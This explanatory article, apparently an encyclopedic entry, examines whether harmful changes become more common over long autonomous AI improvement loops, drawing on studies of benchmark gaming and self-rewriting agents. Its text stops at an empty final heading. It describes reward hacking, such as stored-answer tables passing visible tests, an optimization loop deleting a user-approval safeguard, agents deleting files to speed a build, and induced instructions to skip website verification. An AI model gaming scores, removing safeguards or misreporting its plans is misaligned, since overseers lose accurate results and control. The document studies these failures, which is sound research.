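# Whether risk escalates in long-running autonomous improvement loops

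## How an autonomous improvement loop works

In an autonomous improvement loop, an AI agent repeatedly changes a program, a model or its own code, measures the result, and keeps the changes that score better. The agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands. A person sets the goal, supplies a way to compute a score and starts the loop, and can then leave it alone for hours or days. Programmers use these loops to make software faster, and AI researchers use them to train better models and to redesign the agents themselves.

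Improvement loops are older than language models. For years, automated machine learning (AutoML) systems have run one experiment after another to find better model designs and training settings. An AutoML system usually searches a space of options that an engineer defined beforehand (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025, *AIDE*), whereas a language-model agent can write any code. An agent's action surface is the set of tools, files and kinds of change available to it. Writing free-form code makes this surface far larger than an AutoML system's, which gives the agent far more ways to raise its score.

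### One cycle, step by step

In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, set a coding agent to speed up Liquid, a template engine he created in 2005. A template engine fills the gaps in a page with details such as names and prices. *Shopify/liquid* (Willison, 2026) describes the set-up, which had a file of instructions for the agent and a script that ran 974 unit tests (small automatic checks of the program's behavior) and reported Liquid's speed on a benchmark.

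Each cycle starts with the agent reading the code and the record of earlier attempts, then proposing a change. The agent edits the code and runs the script. If a test fails, the loop rejects the change. If the tests pass, the loop compares the benchmark time with the best time so far. If the program is slower, the loop reverts the edit. If it is faster, the loop accepts the change, and the next cycle starts from the new code. In one cycle, the agent worked on the part of Liquid that splits a template into pieces. That code found the split points with a general pattern-matcher, and the agent proposed searching for a single byte instead, which is about 40% faster. The change cut parsing time by about 12%, so the loop kept it.

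The agent repeats this cycle. Over about 120 experiments, it made 93 commits (saved changes to the code). On the benchmark, Liquid became 53% faster and made 61% fewer memory allocations. Hundreds of people had already tuned this code over 20 years. Most of the gains were small ones that a busy engineer would never get round to, such as storing the text of the numbers 0 to 999 so the program doesn't have to generate it each time.

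The cycle has no built-in stopping point. An engineer who built a similar tool at Shopify gave it the instruction "NEVER STOP LOOPING", and it runs until someone interrupts it or the model's context window fills up.

### What the loop keeps

Loops differ mainly in what they carry over from one step to the next. In a single chain, the agent edits the program, looks at the test results and edits again, and the final version is the output. The loop doesn't revert changes itself, so a change that slows Liquid down stays until the agent notices and repairs it.

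Lütke's run used a variant of a second design, a chain that retains the best result. It was based on a small project that Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released that same month. The agent in Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) may edit one file, which contains a small language model and the code that trains it. Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The loop then measures how many bits per byte the model needs to encode text it did not train on. If the number falls, the loop keeps the edit; otherwise it discards it. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that during a two-day run of Karpathy's, the agent made 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Under this rule, the recorded score can only get better. But the loop also keeps a change that improves the score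 for a bad reason, and every later change builds on it.

AIDE, the system of Jiang and colleagues, stores every solution it has tried in a tree, together with its score, and uses a fixed rule to pick the one to work on next. The agent first drafts several independent solutions. After that, it tries to repair a solution that crashes, up to a limit, and otherwise tries to improve an existing one with exactly one "atomic" change, so that the effect of each change can be measured. At the end, AIDE returns the highest-scoring solution in the tree. On Liquid, it could work on faster searching in one branch and rebuild the memory handling in another, and if the first failed, the second would still be available. However, the rule usually extends the best-scoring solution, so AIDE may keep building on a solution whose score is misleadingly high.

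In the fourth design, the loop improves its own agent. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a coding agent rewrites the code around its language model, including its prompts, tools and working routines, but does not change the model itself. The loop tests each new version on a coding benchmark. It keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent, because a mediocre version may lead to a good one later. When picking the next parent, it favors high-scoring versions with few descendants, but every version has some chance of being picked. Over 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent could not change the rules for keeping and picking versions.

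*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewritten agent only if it beats the best agent so far. A separate agent does the rewriting and does not change during the run. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another variant, Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools in the middle of a task.

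A mistake can spread further in this design, because a flaw in the agent carries over to everything it edits afterwards, whereas a flaw in Liquid stays in Liquid. Not every loop is self-improving, however. Wen (2026) argues in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimization counts as self-improvement only if the gains also make the system better at producing further gains. Lütke's loop did not meet this condition, since the agent was no better at programming after 93 commits than before the first.

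### The score and what it stands for

Lütke presumably wants Liquid to render every shop's pages faster and still correctly. This is the true objective, meaning what the people running the loop want from it. No script can measure it directly, so the loop uses a proxy score, here the benchmark time of a version that passes the tests. The two mostly improve together. Searching for a byte instead of a pattern should help any template, but the stored numbers are less certain to help, because they only matter when a shop's pages print whole numbers below 1,000. Lütke called the overall result "probably somewhat overfit", meaning that some of the gain may appear only on the benchmark and not in ordinary use.

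If the agent had noticed that the benchmark renders the same templates every time, it could have stored the finished pages. The measured time would have dropped to almost nothing and all 974 tests might still have passed, but no shop's pages would have loaded faster. This would have been reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score without a matching gain in the true objective. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so it covers an agent that fits a benchmark's quirks by accident as well as one that sets out to cheat.

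To find out how much of a gain is real, one needs a held-out evaluation, a test that the agent neither sees nor receives feedback from during the search. For Liquid it could be a few hundred shop templates that Lütke keeps elsewhere and runs once, at the end. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, turn the idea into a number. They give a coding agent a specification and a set of visible tests that check features one at a time. Their hidden tests combine the same features and add no new requirement. The reward hacking gap is then

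gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

A program that passes all the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. An ordinary bug that appears only when two features interact adds to the gap just as cheating does, so the gap measures much more than cheating. Zhao and colleagues found such gaps with the single chain, the best-result chain and tree search.

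A test is held out only from the parts of a system that don't see its results. Karpathy's model never trains on the text used to evaluate it, but the loop uses the score on that text to select changes after every experiment, which makes it a proxy score. The 20 improvements also cut the training time of a larger model by 11%, which is better evidence that they were real. In AIDE², the agent working on a task never sees its private score, but the agent that rewrites it uses those scores to choose its next move, so they are a proxy too. Srikanth and colleagues therefore needed four other benchmarks, not used in the run, to show that the gains carried over.

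A constraint is a limit the agent should respect while it raises the score. Some constraints are enforced, as when the script rejects any version of Liquid that fails a test. An instruction not to edit the tests is weaker, because an agent with write access to those files could still edit them. Karpathy's document marks the file that contains the evaluation code "do not modify" but describes no lock on it, and advises users to disable all permissions when they start the agent.

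Other constraints go unwritten because no colleague would need to be told them. When the Shopify engineer ran a loop to shorten a software package's 19.1-second build, the agent sometimes made the build faster by deleting a lot of files. The engineer threw those changes out and kept the good ones, including one based on the discovery that a step was processing all 580 component files when only 105 needed it. The build ended up 65% faster.

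Langfuse, a company whose software stores and manages prompts for language models, ran a loop that rewrote an agent's instructions for moving a customer's prompts into that software. *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* (2026) reports that the score rose from 0.35 to 0.824 in 14 experiments. The original instructions told the agent to present a plan and wait for the user's approval. The test environment had no user, so the agent waited forever and scored zero for correctness on three of the six test cases. The loop deleted the approval step, which raised correctness on those three cases from 0 to 1 in a single experiment, the largest gain of the run, but removed a safeguard that real customers would probably want. The loop also cut the sections on two features that no test covered. Langfuse puts much of the blame on its test environment, which seems fair, and it kept only some of the changes,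 such as a step that makes the agent list every prompt before it touches any code.

### Loops in late 2026

Karpathy thinks agents can work this way on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, and companies have applied the idea well beyond model training. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that algorithms optimized by the coding agent of the same name run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. Google Cloud made the agent generally available to customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement. In GitHub Next's *Autoloop*, a research prototype, the user names a goal, the files the agent may change and a command that outputs a number. The loop then runs on a schedule, and the user merges the results whenever convenient.

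AI laboratories apply agents to their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. One of the company's benchmarks is a simple improvement loop in which the model must speed up the training code of a small AI model while the code still passes correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, according to Anthropic figures repeated in Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop*. By September, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. At OpenAI, researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to Jungco (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.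 Not all of this work takes the form of a loop with a score. Agents do well when they have a score to improve, but they have been weaker at inventing methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to devise a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, and the best attempts achieved 15% of its gains.

### Change number 5 and change number 500

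Helpful changes become rarer as a loop runs. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) examines public logs of loops that improve machine-learning code. In the first two iterations 70% of the changes helped, compared with 43% from the sixth onward, and the average gain fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. A change that does not help wastes only computing time, because the loop reverts it. But the loop keeps accepting whatever raises the score. If most of the real improvements have already been made, more of the changes that still raise the score could be ones that do so without a real improvement, like the stored pages or the deleted approval step, and later changes could then be more dangerous than early ones.

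Langfuse's loop removed its safeguard within 14 experiments, so bad changes can appear early in a run. It is not obvious whether they become more likely as the run continues, but the answer affects how to review a loop left running overnight. By morning it may have run a hundred experiments, perhaps with the permission checks off, and there is seldom time to study every accepted change closely. If the risk stays constant, a reviewer can check a random sample and let the loop run as long as it is useful. If the risk grows, the late changes deserve most of the attention, and it may be better to stop the loop while it is still finding improvements.

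## What "riskier" means and how the escalation argument runs

The five-hundredth change to a program could be riskier than the fifth because it rewrites more of the code, its measured gain is a fluke, it exploits a flaw in the benchmark, or it removes something the agent should have left alone. A reviewer needs a different check for each risk, and a loop can get worse in one way while staying the same in the others.

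### Four kinds of risky change

Some changes are risky only in the sense that they are large or hard to predict. Replacing Liquid's entire parser is riskier in this sense than storing the text of a thousand numbers, even if the new parser turns out to be excellent. Size can be measured by counting the lines or files that a change touches, or by sorting changes into types. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, let a single agent design an image-recognition network over about ten weeks and counted how many of its proposals changed the code and not just the settings. The share rose from 5% to 76% after they gave the agent access to research papers and permission to edit code. Predictability is harder to measure, but the spread of results from similar changes gives some idea of it. If those changes have moved the score by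 anything from −5% to +5%, the effect of the next one is hard to predict.

A measured gain can also be noise. Benchmark times vary a little from run to run, so a loop that keeps the best time will sometimes keep a change that only looked faster by chance. Smith and Winkler (2006) described the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than estimated. In their example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The remedy is to run the old and new versions several more times and check whether the difference persists.

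An exploit passes that check because its gain comes from a flaw in the evaluation that is still there the next time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an edit with no real content that raised a measured pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without breaking any rule. Detecting an exploit requires a different evaluation, such as the hidden tests that Zhao and colleagues used to compute their reward hacking gap. Deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they inspected. Far more often, the agent had built features that worked individually but failed when combined.

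Breaking a constraint or acting outside the task is different because the gain may be real. If an agent speeds up a training run by taking over a colleague's machines, the run does finish sooner, and a held-out evaluation of the model won't reveal the violation. Detecting it requires checking what the agent did. Researchers make this easier by building in opportunities to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives the agent a test set that includes the answers, with instructions to use them only through the official scoring program. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, attach a mock file system to simple text games, hide the solution in one of the files, and record every time the agent opens that file. This count requires no judgment calls, but it misses any misbehavior the designers didn't anticipate.

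A change is harmful if it raises the proxy score while lowering the true objective or breaking a constraint. Size alone doesn't make a change harmful. A fluke, meaning a change that scored higher because of a lucky measurement, is harmful only if it made the program worse. An exploit that leaves the program as good as before is reward hacking but isn't harmful in this sense.

"Lowering" also needs a baseline. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares an AI system's behavior with an ordinary way of doing the task. In its traffic example, self-driving cars raise the average speed on a highway by blocking the on-ramps, and the result is worse than typical human driving. In an improvement loop, the natural baseline is the version of the program just before the change. By that standard, a change can be harmful even if the program is still better than it was when the run began.

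### Rate, share and total

A reviewer who could identify every harmful change in a long run could measure three things. The rate is the fraction of the agent's proposals that are harmful, whether or not the loop keeps them. The share is the fraction of accepted changes that are harmful. The total is the number of harmful changes accumulated so far.

Strong escalation means the rate rises, so the agent proposes harmful changes more often as the run goes on. Weak escalation means the share rises, which can happen even if the agent's behavior doesn't change. A growing total is not evidence of either, because the total grows in any run where harmful changes occur and nobody removes them.

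The total can still be a good reason to worry. If each proposal has a probability *p* of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful proposal among *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.1%, the chance of at least one harmful proposal is about 1% after 10 proposals, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. This chance grows only because the loop has made more proposals. The loop's risk has not escalated, since the thousandth proposal is exactly as likely to be harmful as the first. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about chatbots, which can behave well throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once they answer billions of requests.

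When researchers score whole runs, risk can seem to escalate in longer runs just because the agent has more chances to cheat. Roth and colleagues count a sequence of games as hacked if the agent cheats in any one of them, which is reasonable for comparing models over sequences of equal length. But an agent with an independent 10% chance of cheating in each game would have a hack rate of 27% over three games and 65% over ten.

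The 63% figure also depends on the proposals being independent, which they may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, all of which a single fire can destroy. Similarly, an agent that has found a loophole may use it several times in a row. If harmful proposals came in bursts of ten at the same average rate, only about 10% of runs with 1,000 proposals would contain any, but each of those runs would typically contain about ten.

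The rate of harmful proposals could also fall during a run. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of work fitted agents' results on research-engineering tasks well. If each proposal had a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the same mathematics would give a "half-life" of about 693 proposals, by which point half of all runs would have had at least one harmful proposal. In February 2026 Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton allowed the failure rate to change over time and found that it fell for every model. Both analyses measured failure to complete a task, not harm, and some of the fall may come from mixing agents' strong and weak subjects, since the runs most likely to fail do so early. Still, it would be wrong to assume that the rate of harmful proposals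 must rise in a long run.

Even a real increase may come from the order of the work. The agents in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) work through chains of steps, and exploits become much more common once a chain reaches five steps. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself. A fair test of strong escalation would therefore give the agent similar opportunities early and late.

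All three counts leave out severity. In many technical fields, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, risk means the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. If harmful changes became half as frequent but ten times as severe, risk in this sense would be five times as high, even though both the rate and the share might have fallen.

### Three hard cases

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Suppose an agent tries many seeds and keeps the best. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found it surprisingly easy to get a result well above average this way. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 94.42% for one set-up and over 95% for the luckiest seeds, or more than 10% fewer errors. But when the test data were split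 in two, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02%, so the gain was noise. Discovering this required different test data, because repeating the run with the same seed would have reproduced much the same lucky model.

*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) defends choosing a seed as part of the search for a good model, because some models depend heavily on it. The two positions are compatible, because the agent has found a better model if the seed's advantage carries over to fresh data and only a luckier score if it doesn't. Picking a lucky seed, as some research agents have done, usually isn't harmful by the definition above unless the instructions forbid it. However, the loop then compares every later change with an inflated record, and may throw away small but real improvements.

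Deleting a slow safety check is almost the reverse. If Liquid spent 5% of its time checking that no template used too much memory, the agent could remove the check and get a real speedup from a small edit. The speedup would hold on any number of ordinary templates, and only a template written to use up the memory would reveal the damage. The change would be harmful because Shopify wants the protection, whether or not anyone wrote that down. If another part of the program already did the same check, the deletion would be a good optimization. Somebody therefore has to know what the check was for, because the score and the edit alone aren't enough to classify the deletion.

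A redesign that passes thorough held-out tests and respects every constraint is risky only in the sense that it is a large change, and most of that risk is gone once it passes the tests. The remaining risk is in behavior that no test covers, and a redesign usually leaves more of that than a small edit does. Still, counting such a redesign as harmful would be a serious mistake. In Safdar and Saadeldin's run, the first accepted proposal added a standard component to every block of the network and brought 21 of the 27 percentage points that the agent gained on its first benchmark.

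### The argument for escalation

The case for expecting harmful changes to become more of a problem has five premises:

1. Genuine gains become rarer as the run goes on.
2. Harmful ways to raise the score do not become rarer as fast.
3. The acceptance rule cannot tell the two apart.
4. After failures, the agent turns to harmful options more often.
5. Harm that the loop has accepted makes later harm likelier.

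Premises 1 to 3 are enough for weak escalation. Safdar and Saadeldin's loop accepted 67% of its first six proposals, but only 21% of proposals 14 to 42. Suppose that all the accepted proposals were real gains, and that one further proposal in every hundred was harmful and always passed. Early on, the loop would accept one harmful change for every 67 good ones, so 1.5% of accepted changes would be harmful. Later it would accept one for every 21, or 4.5%. The harmful share would triple even though the agent proposed harmful changes no more often, because useless proposals, which the loop rejects, would have replaced good ones.

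Strong escalation also needs premise 4 or premise 5, because the first three premises don't change what the agent proposes. Each of the two depends on an earlier premise. As gains become rarer, the agent has more failures to react to, and if a rule lets harmful changes through, later harm can build on them.

Premise 1 would be false if real gains, confirmed on a held-out evaluation, kept coming at the same pace. It can also stop being true partway through a run. In Safdar and Saadeldin's run, the success rate recovered to 38% after the researchers widened the agent's action surface, so exhaustion depends on what the agent is able and allowed to do. The acceptance rate can stay high after exhaustion begins. The loop accepted 71% of proposals 7 to 13, but the average gain had already dropped from 5.7 percentage points to 0.3, and small gains are harder to distinguish from noise.

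Premise 2 could be false, because loopholes run out too. Once Liquid stores finished pages, storing them again gains nothing. If the harmful proposals that could pass ran out as quickly as the genuine ones, the harmful share would stay flat. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that when every possible way of behaving is open to an agent, including random ones, raising a proxy can always come at the expense of the true objective, unless one of the two never varies. So harmful ways to raise the score nearly always exist in principle, but the theorem doesn't show how often an agent finds them or whether that changes over a run.

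To refute premise 3, a critic would have to show that the acceptance rule stops nearly all harmful changes, or a growing proportion of them. Stopping most of them is not enough. If the rule caught nine out of ten throughout the run, the shares in the example would be much lower, at 0.15% and 0.47%, but they would still triple. A rule based only on the proxy score can fail badly. Zhao and colleagues asked an agent for a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and used AIDE to run the search. AIDE selected a table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones over a real compiler that passed 53% and 43%.

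Premise 4, which is about how an agent reacts to failure, would be false if harmful proposals were no more common after a string of failures than after successes on equally difficult work. Safdar and Saadeldin saw their agent become more cautious after a bold idea failed, making only small proposals for several turns. This is some evidence against the premise, although they were tracking boldness, and a small change can do harm. On the other side, Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more in harder versions of three puzzle games, though playing a hard game is not the same as failing repeatedly. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, which suggests that difficulty matters more than pressure.

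The worry behind premise 5 is that errors compound. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), which describes an AI system that improves search rankings, warns that rare misalignments could build up over successive rounds until people lose oversight. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls the general phenomenon "misevolution" and reports safety problems in agents that change their own model, memory or tools. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a particularly clear example, an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a self-rewriting agent. The experimenters planted tasks that led the agent to add a standing instruction to skip verifying websites' identities. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. This shows that a harmful change, once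 accepted, can lead to more harm, but the experimenters deliberately induced the change.

Roth and colleagues found something similar without any rewriting. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row with access to the earlier games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. The record of earlier games may have shown it where to find the solution. Some runs may also have been prone to cheating from the start, in which case the first hack reflected that tendency and did not cause the later ones. Researchers could separate these explanations by copying a run, removing the harmful change and all record of it from one copy, and letting both continue. If the two copies produced harmful proposals equally often, premise 5 would be false for that loop.

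Srikanth and colleagues observed the opposite trend in AIDE². They tested the successive rewritten agents on writing code for graphics processors, a kind of task the loop had not used to select agents, and found that reward hacking declined. They could not tell which rewrites caused the decline. The result counts against any general rule that self-rewriting makes agents less honest, but it is a weaker test of premise 5, because AIDE² hides the score used to select agents from the agent doing the task and may have accepted little harm in the first place.

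## What agents propose when easy improvements run out

The argument for escalation starts from the premise that genuine gains become rarer as a loop runs, and that premise holds up well. But when easy improvements run out, agents tend to make small changes of a few familiar kinds rather than gamble on larger and stranger ones.

### A ten-week run

Safdar and Saadeldin asked their agent to design a network under an unusual restriction, so that the agent couldn't copy a standard recipe. The loop kept a change only if it raised accuracy on a fixed set of images. The run took about 100 experiments and about 2,400 GPU-hours. People wrote the instructions and revised them between phases, but the agent chose the experiments.

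It spent the first two phases on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Proposals | Accepted | Average gain per accepted change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5.71 |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 0.32 |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 (21%) | 0.17 |
| 43–67, with research papers and code editing | 8 of 21 (38%) | 0.19 |

The drop from 5.71 to 0.32 comes almost entirely from the first change, which produced about 80% of the total gain. Without it, the first average would be 0.48, and the decline over the first 42 proposals would be gentle.

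Some of the late gains may not have been real. Four of the six changes the loop accepted between proposals 14 and 42 added 0.10 points or less, and the last added 0.01. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so 0.01 points is one image. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every successful experiment with other random seeds, and luck could easily produce a difference that small. The true success rate in this stretch was probably below 21%.

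This is one agent on one problem, and a second run might have gone differently. But other loops slow down in a similar way. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) followed a loop through 500 iterations on each of 47 engineering tasks. The chance of an improvement at iteration *t* fell in proportion to 1/*t*, and the *k*-th improvement on a task was about 1/*k* as large as the first. The median task had seven improvements, and most improvements came in the first 30 iterations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), teams of agents looked for training methods that would correct bad behavior in language models. On average, the teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run.

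### Why gains shrink

Improvement would slow somewhat even if the agent's proposals stayed as good as they were at the start. If someone draws random numbers one after another, the chance that the *t*-th number is the highest so far is 1/*t*, because each of the first *t* numbers is equally likely to be the highest. The expected number of records in 500 draws is about 6.8, counting the first draw, which is very close to the results in *Frontier-Eng*. The match may be partly a coincidence, because a loop's proposals, unlike random draws, build on each other. Still, a falling success rate doesn't by itself mean that the proposals have become worse, because the score they have to beat has gone up.

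The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave another reason in 1930, in a model of how organisms adapt. Fisher's geometric model treats an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. Somewhere in the space is the best possible combination of traits, and the organism is fitter the closer it is to that point. A mutation moves it a distance *r* in a random direction. If the organism has *n* traits and is a distance *d* from the optimum, then for large *n* the chance that the mutation helps is approximately

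P = 1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A tiny step helps almost half the time, because about half of all directions lead closer to the optimum. A step longer than 2*d* never helps, since it overshoots whichever way it goes.

A step's chance of helping depends on its size relative to the distance left. For an organism with 100 traits, a step one-tenth as long as the remaining distance helps about 31% of the time. Once the organism has covered half the distance, a step of the same length helps only 16% of the time, and after three-quarters of the distance, only 2%. So most of the steps that still help are small and can't gain much.

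Safdar and Saadeldin's agent ran into this when it tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each training step alters the network. Raising the rate to 0.001 added 0.77 points and a further increase added 0.19, but raising it to 0.004 lowered the score by 0.55. Very small steps can also fail, because a loop can miss a real improvement that is smaller than the noise in its measurements. The geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out a similar problem in evolution, where a population often loses slightly beneficial mutations by chance.

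Fisher's model assumes random mutations and a single optimum, whereas an agent has some idea of what it is doing and a program may have many good designs. The model also doesn't predict which steps an agent will propose, only which would succeed. An agent could respond to repeated failures by proposing bigger steps, most of which would fail. Whether agents do this is an empirical question.

### Retreat after failure

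Safdar and Saadeldin's agent did the reverse. After a bold attempt failed, it became cautious even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt, and it stayed cautious until someone prompted it to be bold again.

The clearest case came at the end of the run, when the agent was working on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with instructions to propose bold structural ideas. It had some success with a form of the network's attention mechanism that used less computation. This mechanism weighs features against each other. The agent's next five proposals were all variations on it, and all failed. During this stretch, the agent wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation. The sixth proposal used a different mechanism but scored 0.52 points below the best version, and the team ended the run.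 Anyone monitoring such a loop should therefore look at the changes themselves, because the agent's stated plans may not match what it does next.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this timidity to the keep-or-revert rule. The rule amounts to greedy hill-climbing, which accepts only changes that improve the current version, so it gets stuck when no single change helps, even if a very different design would be better. Because the loop kept a single version and tested one change at a time, the agent could not develop two designs side by side, return to an earlier version, or combine two ideas that fail separately but might work together. They attribute the agent's retreat after failures and its reliance on famous papers to the model itself. These explanations are their interpretation of a single run, and they did not test them by changing the rule.

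*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) reports such a test, and the acceptance rule made almost no difference. When the loop used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum, the score on one task changed by 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under every rule, the agents settled on conventional settings. A standard optimization algorithm with no language model found an unusual combination that none of the agents found. However, the task was to tune a handful of settings, which leaves little room for the rival designs Safdar and Saadeldin had in mind.

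*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes what agents propose to both the model and the rule for accepting edits. In this account, a language model starts out preferring the kinds of edit that were common in its training data, such as adjusting the learning rate. Such small adjustments often produce a slight but dependable gain, whereas structural changes frequently make things worse, so the rule accepts the small ones more often. The agent then reads a history full of accepted adjustments and proposes more of them.

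Their measurements fit this account. They ran loops on four language-model tasks for 500 iterations and grouped the edits by purpose. The number of distinct groups fell by 50–70%, although the text of the edits stayed as varied. In the task of training a small language model, the first 50 or so iterations mixed many kinds of edit, but by iteration 200, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the model during training). At iteration 257 the agent lengthened the warm-up period from 200 steps to 240, and at iteration 289 it cut it to 220. Making the model's output more random barely helped preserve variety. Favoring rare kinds of edit and rejecting near-duplicates worked much better, reducing the loss of variety from 68% to 28%.

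Many of these harmless-looking late edits improved little except the score. By iteration 300, the gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests. He and colleagues also ran a loop that picked edits at random from a fixed set collected from the model at the start. On the small language model, the agent reduced the prediction error inside the loop by 0.142, and the random loop reduced it by 0.073. On the separate tests, the two gains were almost identical, at about 0.058 and 0.057. Over 300 iterations, the agent therefore achieved a better score than the random loop but hardly any more real improvement. A reviewer who checks only large or surprising changes would miss this problem.

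Agents do not always settle on one kind of method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, most teams did so partway through, but three of the ten kept exploring to the end. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyzes 10,000 experiments in which variety fell sharply and later rose above its earlier peak. The agents' instructions periodically forced them to try something different, so this rebound is not evidence that agents explore more when left alone.

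### A stuck agent or an exhausted task

A loop can stop improving because few improvements are left, or because the agent no longer finds those that remain. Running the same agent on the same task several times can show the difference. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) gave eight identical agents the same programming task, and their best scores ranged from 68 to 100, so the agent that stopped at 68 still had improvements left to find.

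Cai and colleagues also measured how far each agent moved between one program and the next. They had a language model judge which programs took similar approaches, and used its answers to place every program on a map, with distances in units of the median step. On a puzzle about packing shapes, no ordinary run took a step longer than 4.4 units after the first quarter of its budget. Late in another run, they made four copies of the agent, which kept all the files but started with an empty chat history. Three of the copies moved at most one unit. The fourth jumped 43 units to a different approach, and that run finished with a score of 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for ordinary runs. When the map was drawn a second way, the jump was only 10 units, but this was still more than twice as far as any ordinary run moved.

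The agent thus took its boldest step in the experiment after its history was cleared, not after a build-up of failures. Across 11 tasks, clearing the history without copying the agent raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 is the best result. Copying the agent without clearing its history raised the score to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. A single chain of changes and a long history both seem to keep agents close to their current solutions, which gives Safdar and Saadeldin's explanation some support after all.

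Ji and Ding found that language models also get worse at picking promising changes as a run goes on. They took 366 pairs of proposals from public logs and asked models which proposal in each pair would improve the program more. In most pairs, one proposal had worked and the other had not. They asked about each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only if the two answers agreed. Early in a run, 82.8% of the verdicts were right. Once the loop had accepted three or more changes, only 56.9% were, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the models reached a verdict on 85% of pairs, up from 76%. Ji and Ding call this the "confidence cliff".

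The models in this test had no information about earlier attempts, so their late accuracy of 56.9% probably understates what an agent with a log can do. Late accuracy was 70.8% when the models were given the full history. It was 83.5%, as good as early in the run, when they were given only a short list of similar attempts and whether each had worked. Ji and Ding compared different decisions at different depths and could not hold difficulty constant, so the late choices may also have been harder.

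They then built the short list into a working loop, called Rehearse, which proposes several changes and runs the most promising. In the second half of a 100-experiment run, Rehearse gained 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary loop gained 0.3. On a forecasting task, it reduced the error by a further 17.7 points, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary loop. The ordinary loops had slowed down while plenty of improvements were still available.

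Clearing an agent's memory helps in one study, while improving it helps in another. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents about halfway through a run and erased their chat history, notes and code comments, leaving only the program. For six of the seven models, the next version scored lower than it did with the memory intact, by between 0.04 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they looked only at the next version, while Cai and colleagues let their agents work for much longer. Memory probably both helps an agent find the next small improvement and makes it less likely to abandon its approach. Li and colleagues describe cases of both effects, with some agents avoiding known dead ends and others carrying forward a mistaken conclusion.

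Premise 1 holds whether the task is exhausted or the agent is stuck. An improvement that the agent never proposes can't enter the program, so genuine gains become rarer among accepted changes. But a plateau alone doesn't prove that the task is exhausted, and a fresh start may be safer than giving the agent new permissions.

### Widening the action surface

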